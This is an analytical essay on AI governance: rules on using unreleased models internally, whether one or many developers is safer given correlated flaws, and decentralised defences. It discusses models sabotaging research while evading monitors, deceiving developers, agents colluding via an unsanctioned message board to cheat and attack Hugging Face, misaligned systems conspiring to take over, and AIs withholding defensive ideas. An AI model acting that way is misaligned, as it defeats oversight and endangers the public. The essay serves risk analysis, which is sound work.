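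Under Anthropic's steps, the company may use a new model to develop a better one after two weeks, while the public may have to wait much longer for either model. The launch pause protects people from misuse, but it also widens the gap between the models Anthropic has and those outsiders can examine.

### Patel's amendment

On 2 December the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed adding a condition to Amodei's waiting period. No company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. Brinton had proposed a similar rule on 24 November, under which companies could use only publicly released models for their own research, but with no 90-day wait after release.

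Patel would let companies keep a model private as long as they didn't use it to develop another. They could also take time to build safeguards, and could train the public version to refuse frontier AI research so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to improve their own systems. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for internal research only if Fable was also available to the public.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January 2027 and has it ready for public release on 1 March.

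| Rule | Earliest use in capabilities research | If the company never releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day experiment | 15 January | 15 January |
| Brinton's rule | 1 March | Never |
| Amodei's waiting period, at 90 days | 1 April | 1 April |
| Patel's amendment | 30 May | Never |

The proposals differ most in the last column. Amodei's rule would allow a company to keep all its best models secret if it started each round of research three months late, but under Patel's it could not do the research while keeping them secret.

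Patel expects companies to keep new models secret if nothing stops them. Releasing a model takes a lot of work on filters, interfaces, legal questions and arrangements with cloud providers, and the staff who do this work could be speeding up research instead. He also expects releases to become unpopular once each new model threatens another group of office workers, which would give companies a political reason to develop AI in secret.

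Meanwhile, customers are becoming less important to the companies. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel, who cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and devotes more than 70% of its computing power to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. If these estimates are right, sales are a weaker guarantee of public access than they were a year ago. But Anthropic still needs money to pay for its computing power, so it may not be able to do without customers for some time.

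The amendment would apply to a single developer as well as to several. A single state project would have to give the public some version of each model before building on it. That would be very hard to reconcile with the classified programme Kokotajlo fears.

### Does safe research require everything that safe release does?

Patel's central claim is that the problems a company must solve to make a model safe for the public are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model to build its successor. If so, any model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for AI research. He compares a company that keeps such a model for research to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with a baby.

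The claim is convincing when the model itself is the danger. A company that can't trust a model to report honestly on a customer's code has even less reason to trust it to train a stronger system. The model could corrupt the training data or leave weaknesses in the sealed environments where the company will test later models. Most of the worries that Mills reports are of this kind, as was the deception that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A rule that covered only release would have let OpenAI keep using that model to develop others.

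A model can be unfit for release but acceptable for internal research if its only fault is that it would help a malicious user. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. If outsiders make 10,000 attempts, about ten will succeed. The same filter is good enough for internal use if the company's 3,000 vetted employees make no attempts. Limiting access to employees reduces the risk even if some of them are untrustworthy, because a company can check who its employees are, record everything they do and dismiss them.

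Good employees don't protect against a misaligned model. Much of the internal work also involves agents instructing other agents, with no person reading each exchange. Referring to these "agent swarms", Patel argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping with a bioweapon, the company certainly can't trust them to catch sabotage.

That inference is too quick, because the two kinds of monitor need different success rates. A bioweapon filter has to stop nearly every attempt, because one success could be a disaster and blocking one user doesn't stop the next. A sabotage monitor may need to catch the model only once, since a single clear case can show that the company shouldn't trust the model. A monitor that catches 10% of attempts would be useless as a bioweapon filter. But if a model tried to sabotage its developer's research 50 times, the same monitor would have a more than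 99% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of catching it at least once.

This calculation is too favourable to the companies in some ways, because it assumes that the attempts are independent, that the early ones do no irreparable damage, and that managers act on the first warning. A capable model might make only a few attempts and choose those its monitors were least likely to notice. Sabotage can also look like an ordinary programming error, whereas a request for a pathogen is fairly easy to recognise. So we can't tell for certain from the strength of a company's misuse filters whether its internal monitoring is adequate.

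The subset claim fails in cases like Anthropic's pause on launches, where the stated obstacle is misuse. Patel's amendment would stop capabilities research with the unreleased models until the filters improved, even if the models' alignment was excellent. Someone who wants AI development to slow down anyway will see this as an advantage, but that argument is separate from the one about trust.

### What ninety days in public would show

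AdamYedidia finds most of Patel's case persuasive but doubts that a trouble-free public period would be much evidence that a model is safe for AI research. Simple statistics show why this doubt is justified. If something does not happen in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). After a billion public conversations with no sabotage, the rate of sabotage in such conversations is probably below three in a billion, but that limit may not hold for AI research.

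But few of those conversations would resemble the work of building a frontier model. If one in a million did, there would be only 1,000 relevant trials, and the upper limit on the sabotage rate would be 0.3%. If a company then gave the model a million research tasks, it could sabotage up to 3,000 of them without contradicting the public record. Even that limit assumes customers would have recognised sabotage.

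Patel's concession makes the problem worse, because if the public version refuses to do frontier AI research, the public never sees the model doing the work that the waiting period is supposed to make safe. The version used inside the company could also differ from the public one in its safeguards or later training. A fault from their shared early training might show up in both versions, but a fault from training the internal model as a researcher would not show up in the public one.

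No other test could settle the matter in that time either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no established method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

Public use can still reveal visible faults, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery, and it gives governments an early look at what the next generation of research will start from. Patel also hopes the rule would alert the public, stop one company from gaining enormous power in secret, and make the race between developers less intense. None of these benefits depends on the 90 days proving that a model is safe.

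Outsiders can also examine a model without a public release. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they interviewed employees about 15 times and studied internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Members of the public would have been very unlikely to reach that judgement just by using Claude.

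METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it covered, so even a 90-day wait would have ended before the review appeared, and a 14-day wait long before. Anthropic could also decide what the public learned. METR's companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying it could help other developers. A customer who notices something wrong with a public model sees much less than METR did but can tell anyone about it.

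### Rushed releases, copying and misuse

Mowshowitz understands why Patel proposed the amendment but fears that "the incentives would be too perverse". The most obvious perverse incentive is to release models too early. Under Amodei's rule, a company that skips ten days of pre-release testing can't start building its next model any sooner, because the waiting period begins when training ends. Under Patel's, it can start ten days sooner. Patel wants companies to take their time over honesty and safeguards, but under his rule each day they spend on that work before release would delay the next model by a day.

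A government could counter this by testing models before release and blocking those that fail. Amodei also wants it to have these powers, and without them the amendment could easily do harm.

A company might also comply in name only. It could offer the model at a price few could pay, allow each customer only a few questions a day, or publish a much weaker version. A regulator would have to specify how many people must be able to use the model and how closely it must match the internal one. The second requirement is harder to write because Patel allows the public version to refuse some kinds of work.

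The amendment would also give officials a new way to control research. The White House restricted access to some new models in 2026. If 90 days of public use became a legal condition for research, an order restricting a model could also stop its developer from building the next one. That could be useful in an emergency, but it would also let an administration do serious harm to a company it disliked.

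Another objection concerns national security. Foreign developers can collect a released model's answers and train their own models on them, a method called distillation. Having the model refuse to do AI research, as Patel suggests, would not prevent this, because answers about programming or mathematics are also good training material. Theft of the weights is a smaller concern because they stay private, although running the model on more cloud providers' machines gives thieves more places to attack.

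American companies would lose time as well. Lifland estimates that Amodei's waiting period alone would delay them by two months, and Patel's amendment would add however long each release took to prepare. The American lead is 6 to 12 months at most, so it would survive the delay, but not by a wide margin. Brinton believes that the United States could keep its lead under such a rule, and that secrecy intensifies the race unnecessarily. Fudenberg and Koh's finding about hidden progress gives some support to the claim about secrecy, but a Chinese developer outside the rule might take the opportunity to catch up.

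The most serious objection is mass misuse. A determined user can keep trying new prompts until one gets past a model's safeguards, and if the model is capable enough, a single failure might be enough to cause serious harm. Patel answers that a company that can't prevent this should delay release and keep the model out of its research in the meantime. That protects the public only if the company does wait, but each week of waiting would delay its next model by a week.

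A narrower rule could avoid putting this pressure on companies. A developer could use an unreleased model for capabilities research if the model and its monitoring had met every standard for release except those on misuse by outsiders. This would keep the strongest part of Patel's argument, that a company shouldn't use a model to build its successor if it can't trust the model with customers. But the rule would lose the benefits of public use, and someone outside the company would have to confirm why the company hadn't released the model, because companies will find it easier to say that a model is too powerful for the public than to admit that they can't control it.

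## Is one misaligned system among many more dangerous than one system alone?

If five companies each use their best model to build the next one, a hidden fault could pass into the new model at any of the five. But each company also has four rivals with similarly capable systems, which might expose a faulty system or limit the damage it does. People who want a single project worry mostly about the extra chances of failure, while their opponents count on the other four systems to catch or contain a faulty one.

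### The urn argument

A reader of Hadshar and Davidson's analysis of a Western merger replied that they had missed an important argument for merging. The reader compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn that holds both aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, and one misaligned system could be catastrophic, so the reader argued that the world should draw as few balls as possible. The image comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some inventions would devastate civilisation unless it had unusually strong controls.

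Racing increases the danger because hurried companies build a larger share of misaligned systems. But even without a race, five companies would have five chances to build one. Armstrong's race model leaves out the danger from the losing companies' systems, because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

The urn argument assumes that attack is easier than defence, and the reader gave several reasons to think it is. People die easily and, unlike AI systems, have no backup copies. A system might gain control by threatening only a small number of people. Engineered diseases also seem to favour the attacker. If so, an aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one provides little protection. The reader accepted that some defences would work, but thought most of them, such as controlling who may use advanced computing infrastructure, were forms of centralisation.

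A single project also risks producing a misaligned system more than once, since it trains one model after another. Its advantage is that it can stop between models. The reader wanted it to inspect each system carefully, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and train another only once the odds of alignment had improved. A project that hurried from each model to the next to stay ahead of China would lose most of this advantage.

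### What one aligned system could do

Davidson replied that one success could help everyone, just as one failure could hurt everyone. A responsible company might share an alignment method that keeps working on stronger systems, show by experiment that ordinary training produces models that seek power, or develop safe practices that its rivals could afford to copy. The reader put the chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe at 75% for a shared method, 30% for the evidence and 20% for the practices, if a company did these things, but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors.

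Davidson then compared five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with one project that has a two-in-five chance of having solved it. He expected the odds to be better with the five. The average share of aligned systems is the same in both cases, but the five projects are certain to produce two aligned systems alongside three misaligned ones, whereas nothing would oppose the single project's system if it were misaligned. Davidson thought that good examples would outweigh bad ones for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single organisation would usually spend less on testing than a field of developers, so a deceptive system could fool it more easily.

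Davidson made a similar argument in the discussion of Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario in which misaligned systems take over the world. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that good defensive technology could prevent a clean victory for the AI. Davidson pointed out that if Buterin is right, it may be enough for one developer to solve alignment, which is a reason to oppose a single project.

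Kokotajlo thought an aligned system six months behind a misaligned one would probably lose, because the stronger system could sabotage its rival's defences or invent an attack the rival hadn't foreseen. Davidson replied that a takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so a six-month lag seemed tolerable. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Judging by their public models, they met that condition early in 2026. But Kokotajlo also expected that aligning a system would set a company back by more than three months, so the careful companies would fall behind.

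Arguments that just count systems have a serious problem if skipping precautions helps a company get ahead. If one system in five is misaligned and misalignment is unrelated to the speed of development, the misaligned system will be the strongest only one time in five. It will be the strongest much more often if companies take the lead by skipping precautions. A misaligned leader might also get rid of its rivals, so a country that starts with five developers may have fewer by the time it needs them. Kokotajlo suggests that the leader could arrange a merger by political manoeuvring, or drive other companies out of business with better products.

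### Five draws or one

Suppose each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of building a misaligned system. The chance that at least one system is misaligned is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the chance that all five are misaligned is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If a single project with the same 10% chance builds the only system, both figures are 10%.

If each developer has an independent one-in-ten chance of building a misaligned system, having five developers instead of one roughly quadruples the risk of disaster when a single misaligned system is enough to cause it. The risk falls to one in 100,000 if a single aligned system is enough to prevent disaster, because all five would have to be misaligned. People who agree on these probabilities can still disagree about which structure is safer, because the answer depends on whether defence can keep up with attack.

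Probably neither extreme is right. Let *v* be the chance that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe even though at least one aligned system exists. If *any* is the chance that at least one of the five systems is misaligned, and *all* is the chance that they all are, the risk with five developers is *all* + *v* × (*any* − *all*). If failures are independent, this equals the single project's 10% risk when *v* is about 24%. In that case, five developers are safer only if aligned systems would contain a misaligned one more than three times in four, which is a demanding standard but much less demanding than perfect defence.

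### When developers share a flaw

The figure of one in 100,000 depends entirely on the assumption of independence, which is hard to believe. Another participant in the discussion of Buterin's reply, abramdemski, argued that even hundreds or thousands of top AI companies would all train AI with similar methods and data. If a shared method introduces a hidden fault, every company that uses it will have that fault. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, a hospital with two generators has no real backup if both run on the same contaminated fuel.

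Suppose each developer's chance of misalignment is still 10%, but there is an 8% chance of a shared flaw that makes all five systems misaligned. Without that flaw, each developer has an independent chance of about 2.2% of producing a misaligned system, which brings its total chance back to 10%. The chance that at least one system is misaligned is now about 18%, and the chance that all five are is about 8%.

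| Arrangement | At least one system misaligned | All systems misaligned | Risk of catastrophe if *v* is 10% | Risk of catastrophe if *v* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five developers, independent | 41% | 0.001% | 4% | 20% |
| Five developers, with a shared flaw | 18% | 8% | 9% | 13% |

The shared flaw weakens both arguments. In the worst case, five developers are no longer four times as dangerous as one, because their failures mostly happen together instead of adding up. In the best case, they lose nearly all of their advantage, because when the shared flaw occurs no aligned system is left to defend anyone. The value of *v* at which the two structures are equally risky falls only from 24% to 21%, but the choice between them matters much less, since having five developers instead of one can now reduce the risk by at most 2 percentage points or increase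 it by at most 8.

The shared flaw also makes a failure more likely to involve every system. If each system's chance of being misaligned is independent, about four in five failures involve just one misaligned system, which the four aligned ones could oppose. With the shared flaw, only about half of failures involve just one, and in nearly all the rest, all five systems are misaligned.

Racing might also raise the 10% figure, and outside scrutiny might lower it. If one misaligned system is enough for a disaster and failures are independent, each of five developers would need to get its own risk down to about 2% to match a single project at 10%. Scrutiny alone seems unlikely to make every company five times as safe. If one aligned system is enough for defence, each of the five could have a 63% chance of failure and still match the single project, so even a reckless race would do little harm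 as long as the companies were reckless in different ways. But if haste led them all to adopt the same unreliable method, and raised the chance of a shared flaw from 8% to 12%, five developers would be worse than one whatever the value of *v*.

A shared flaw has one benefit for detection, which is that discovering one misaligned model provides evidence about the others. If failures are independent, each of the other models still has a 10% chance of being misaligned after the discovery. In the shared-flaw example, that chance rises to about 80%, so every other developer has an urgent reason to check its own model.

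Several teams are also more likely than one to make that discovery. If each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of noticing the shared flaw, the chance that at least one does is 67%, compared with 20% for a single project with one team. Having more teams only helps if they look in different ways and the one that finds the flaw tells the others. A company might be reluctant to announce that its best model was misaligned, and a state project might classify the finding. After Betley's group published its finding of emergent misalignment in an OpenAI model, other researchers could look for it in other developers' models.

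### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models that seem independent may share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems appear to process information in similar ways. No one has measured how often frontier models share a hidden misaligned goal, but researchers have measured how often different models give the same wrong answer, which is easier to measure.

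*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, using data from two public leaderboards. It counts only questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on many right answers. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

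Having different developers did little to reduce shared errors. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on Helm, and about 7 points more often on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the developer, and more accurate models made more similar errors even if they came from different companies. So the most accurate models, which a country would most want to use as checks on one another, may be the most likely to fail together. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

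Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, questioned how to read results like these. Two students who have never met will have correlated exam results if both fail the hard questions and pass the easy ones. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer option, the correlations on the same two leaderboards shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the 2025 study.

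But the correction can hide a blind spot that all the models share. A researcher has to estimate how difficult a question is from the models' own answers, so the questions affected by the blind spot will look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone but correlated once other companies' models were added. They could not tell whether the models on Helm were independent or so alike that the method couldn't detect the similarity.

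The same difficulty affects a result about forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers, and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. But these figures exaggerate how much the three models have in common, because part of the correlation comes from the events themselves. For example, if two forecasters always say 50%, both are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors are perfectly correlated.

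The choice between one project and several depends more on whether models fail together than on why they do. If alignment is so hard that every company fails at it, no aligned system will exist to defend anyone, even if the companies share no data or methods. The cause still matters for the remedy, because companies could reduce flaws from shared data by training on different data, but that would help much less if alignment is hard for everyone.

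### Can one model check another?

Davidson's argument works only if an aligned system, or the people using it, can recognise that another system is misaligned. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this task. They had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered exam questions correctly. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model it marked, adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

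Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. The average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84. Some of this reflected real differences in ability, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model from Alibaba judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model from Meta 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

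Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so they doubted that difficulty explained the trend. This finding doesn't directly contradict Jo and colleagues, whose correction mainly concerns how much models agree overall, not whether agreement rises with capability. All of Goel's models are old by December 2026 standards, and the trend may have changed since. If it has continued, AI checkers will become less independent as people rely more on AI to check AI.

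*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result in software, from a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. A second developer's model therefore still has some use as a check.

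The alternative, a single project using copies of one model to check each other, may be worse. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model, all forecasting honestly, were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone. If a project asked thousands of copies of its best model to inspect one another, their judgments would have very little independence.

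But a single project could deliberately build a checker that differs from its main model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to measure the difference. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs, as a computer compresses a file. Two answers that compress much better together than apart have patterns in common, even if they don't mean the same thing. They adjusted for the length of the answers and the characters in them, then used the remaining similarity to predict which models would give the same wrong answers on ten other tests.

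Models with fewer patterns in common made fewer of the same mistakes, but the link was modest (average correlation −0.22). After controlling for common patterns, differences in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict fewer shared errors. When groups of five models decided by majority vote, groups chosen to be as different as possible gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Choosing checkers for their differences is therefore worthwhile, but the improvement is far smaller than it would be if their errors were independent. Two deliberately different systems in one project might even be better checks on each other than two companies' models trained in nearly the same way.

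None of these studies measured misalignment. A wrong answer to a chemistry question involves no attempt to conceal anything, and two models could share all their factual errors while having quite different goals. The closest evidence from real systems is AISI's finding that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in the same cybersecurity tests. That suggests rival companies' training can produce similar faults, but two models in two challenges are too few to show how often this happens. The 8% in the example is therefore an assumption, though the evidence does support a figure well above the 0.001% that independence implies.

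### Faults that spread from model to model

Different companies' models can also end up with the same flaw if one company trains its model on the output of another's. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an example they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to have a preference, such as a love of cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes developed the same preference, although nothing in its training data mentioned cats.

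If misaligned goals could spread this way, a company could inspect every line of its training data and find nothing wrong. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes this less worrying. LoRA is a training method that saves computing power by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small add-on instead. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

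The effect also depended on the student having the same standing instructions as in training. In one test, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers with those instructions but in only 13% without any, compared with 9% before training. A hidden trait that largely disappears when someone changes the opening instructions is unlikely to cause a failure across the whole industry.

Other experiments are less reassuring. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) tested a teacher and student from different families, using up to 100,000 training examples, compared with 10,000 in Nief's experiments. The researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was some other model, such as GPT, removed every mention of that name from its output, and trained Google's Gemma on the result. They tried five identities, and each time the teacher's assigned identity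 became Gemma's top-ranked answer about what model it was. Preferences for animals and plants passed to the student more weakly and less consistently. The paper concludes that developers shouldn't treat a change of model family as a reliable safeguard.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested whether misalignment passes from a teacher model to student models trained to imitate its predictions on harmless text. The misalignment passed on most strongly when a model from the teacher's own family had written the text, but it also passed on substantially when other models had written it. Imitating a misaligned model's predictions is a much more direct route than training on a few of its answers from the internet.

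These results show a drawback of wide access. Publishing a model lets outsiders look for its faults, but it also lets other developers train on its output and perhaps acquire the same faults. A secret model whose output was never released would be less likely to share faults with other developers' models, although fewer people could inspect it. The danger is greatest when many developers copy the same leading model, because one company's mistake could then affect all their systems, even though they may appear to be independent safeguards.

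### Would misaligned systems work together?

In the same discussion of Buterin's reply, Lukas Finnveden also wrote that if several superintelligent systems exist and all of them are misaligned, they will probably have both the motive and the ability to cooperate, overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Having different developers wouldn't help. In the five-developer model, this worry hardly matters if failures are independent, since all five systems are misaligned in only 1 in 100,000 cases. With the shared flaw, all five are misaligned in 8% of cases, so Finnveden's point becomes more important as developers share more flaws.

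Copies of the same model can cooperate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the Hugging Face break-in through an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reported that about 1,200 agents had used the board to help one another cheat and that 700 had joined the attack. All of them came from one developer, so the incident isn't evidence that rival companies' models would cooperate. It is a reminder that a single project would in practice have thousands of copies with the same faults, rather than one system.

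Rival systems might have reasons to betray one another. Another participant, GideonF, pointed out that if three misaligned systems split the world's future resources equally, each would get a third, so humanity could offer one of them 80% to help defeat the other two. Davidson added that one defector would be enough, because it could report all the rest. The more conspirators there are, the more likely it is that at least one will defect, if they decide independently. If each of five had a 10% chance of informing on the others, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did. But a shared flaw could make them all equally unwilling to inform.

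Thane Ruthenis rejected the idea of such a bargain, arguing that unaided people can't enforce an agreement with a superintelligence or check that the agreement is genuine. The superintelligence would therefore betray them as soon as they stopped being useful. If they asked it for tools to verify the deal, it would supply ones that didn't work.

Finnveden agreed that cooperation among the AI systems wasn't certain, but gave several reasons to expect it. The systems would probably find a way to communicate. People were unlikely to make them a credible offer of a large share of future resources. And once AI was capable enough, people probably couldn't tell which systems were misaligned, or which proposals would really leave humans in charge. A system that informed on the others would then be of little use, because people couldn't judge whether it was lying.

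Davidson thought people had some advantages as negotiating partners. They have courts and contracts that they intend to keep respecting, while systems plotting to seize power would be planning to break the law, so they could hardly rely on it to enforce their promises to each other. He compared these systems to revolutionaries who turn on each other after they win. He also noted that people might not have to offer much if a system gained little from resources beyond a certain amount. Some evidence against a conspirator might also be easy for people to understand, such as proof that it had tried to copy its weights out of the company.

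Finnveden replied that the systems wouldn't have to trust each other's promises, because they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. He thought it less than 50% likely that people would offer a large share of future resources, even if doing so would save them. Davidson accepted that superintelligent systems would eventually become competent at making deals and that people might not. But he pointed out that a few people could make the offer without the agreement of all humanity. Finnveden doubted that they could make such an offer secure without a government behind them, since others could later reverse any legal rights they had granted.

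Ruthenis is probably right about a system far more intelligent than any human, because people would have no way to check what it told them. Davidson's case is stronger for systems only somewhat more capable than people, which still depend on human institutions and leave evidence that experts can follow. At that stage, several developers would give people a capable system with different goals that might gain by exposing another. A single project can't easily provide this, because copies of one model have less reason to expose each other.

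Governments could try to make cooperation harder by buying from several companies. Finnveden thought it plausible that the American government would want more than one supplier of AI for its military, so that different units ran on different systems. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build up forces that would survive the failure of any one company's AI. But he predicted that it wouldn't, because this would slow it down in the race with China and officials would already have convinced themselves that the leading company's systems were aligned.

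## Can widely deployed AI help society defend itself against a misaligned system?

Rival AI systems protect people from a misaligned one only if they can counter it, for example by fixing software flaws before it exploits them or detecting a new virus within hours. Vitalik Buterin wants societies to build such protections early. His strategy, defensive acceleration or d/acc, is to speed up technologies that protect people without needing a central authority.

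In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%. He also fears that giving one organisation all the power would create a Big Brother nobody could escape. Air filters and secure software could reduce the first danger without adding to the second.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applied this thinking to a misaligned superintelligence. In the *AI 2027* scenario, by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates AI research and wrongly believes the resulting AI is aligned. In the ending Buterin discusses, the United States races China instead of slowing down, and an AI named Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it silently infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the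 survivors.

Buterin objects that the leading AI in this scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He expects AI to advance more slowly, but accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument and asks what would happen if both sides got the new technology.

### Biological attack

Buterin would start by cleaning the air in buildings with filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps. He would add sensors that tell people within hours that they have an infection, and new ways to strengthen the immune system. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, early warning threefold and stronger immunity 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold cut. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut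 would bring that to one or fewer, and the disease would stop spreading.

The result depends heavily on those guesses. If better air and early warning each only halved transmission, the total would be 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6, and measles would keep spreading. The weapons in the scenario also spread without symptoms, so early warning works only if the sensors can detect a virus nobody has seen before. PCR tests can't, because they look for known genetic sequences, so Buterin hopes for devices that continuously sequence whatever is in the environment. He admits that his measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), though he thinks neither could produce such a sudden victory.

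His argument doesn't require the defences to stop an attack completely. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it from trying. But an AI with no deadline could wait and weaken the defences in the meantime. Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post about the essay, suggested that it could make preparing for disasters unfashionable, sell filters that stop every virus except one, and keep a list of everyone who owns a filter.

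Kokotajlo accepted that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario, which he and his co-authors had kept short and simple. But he distinguished between preventing a quick massacre and preventing Consensus-1 from winning a war. France, for example, might have a power grid that no AI could hack and still lose to an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories.

### Hacking and persuasion

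Filters and sensors are little use if Consensus-1 can switch them off or persuade people not to install them. Buterin therefore sets three conditions for his defences to work. Local authorities must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack every country's defences at once, or to control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

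He treats the first condition as a choice governments can still make. They could all depend on one contractor or combine local and open-source technology. Finnveden doubted that American police forces could hold out against a national military run by AI, even if they used different systems.

Buterin is more optimistic about defence against hacking than most security experts. An attacker who alone has a superhuman tool for finding bugs will find a lot of them, but if everyone has such a tool, developers can run it on their own code and fix the bugs before release. He expects some bugs to survive, either because people's intentions are hard to specify or because nobody spends money on securing unimportant software. Neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. His chart of falling bug rates is thin evidence because it came from an AI-written survey. His better argument is that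 if 100 million superintelligent copies can't write secure code, superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes.

To counter persuasion, he wants people to have an AI on their own devices that acts in their interests and warns them of manipulation. An early example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours. The assistant could be somewhat weaker than the AI it guards against, and at first only politicians, officials and key company staff would need one.

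Kokotajlo replied that in his scenario nobody learns to make an AI loyal to anyone. A Chinese company might have a system strong enough to serve as a check, but it would be misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust it. Lifland thought it mattered more whether people could tell if an AI was aligned. He thought a superintelligence could probably prevent them from finding out, but a slightly superhuman system might not be able to.

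Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, objected that defences don't appear just because they are possible. He asked why, if defensive AI tends to stay ahead, nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of delusions caused by other AI before those delusions became a problem.

### Who would build the defences?

A more basic weakness of Buterin's plan is that people would rely on AI to invent most of these defences. abramdemski pointed out that if all the best systems were working together against humanity, they could fail to produce any defence that would hinder them, or produce a poor version of it.

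Davidson thought misaligned AIs would have trouble withholding ideas for defensive technologies without getting caught. OpenBrain's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and separately ask human experts for 50. If the AI left out an excellent idea that the experts had included, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI to stop withholding ideas. But this training might instead teach it to withhold only ideas that the experts would also miss.

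Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. If outside experts listed the ten best things OpenAI could do to avoid concentrating power, the company would quite plausibly be doing none of them. Few people would conclude that OpenAI was evil, because people disagree about what it should be doing. Similarly, Consensus-1 could conspicuously fund many kinds of defensive projects but not the ones that would stop it.

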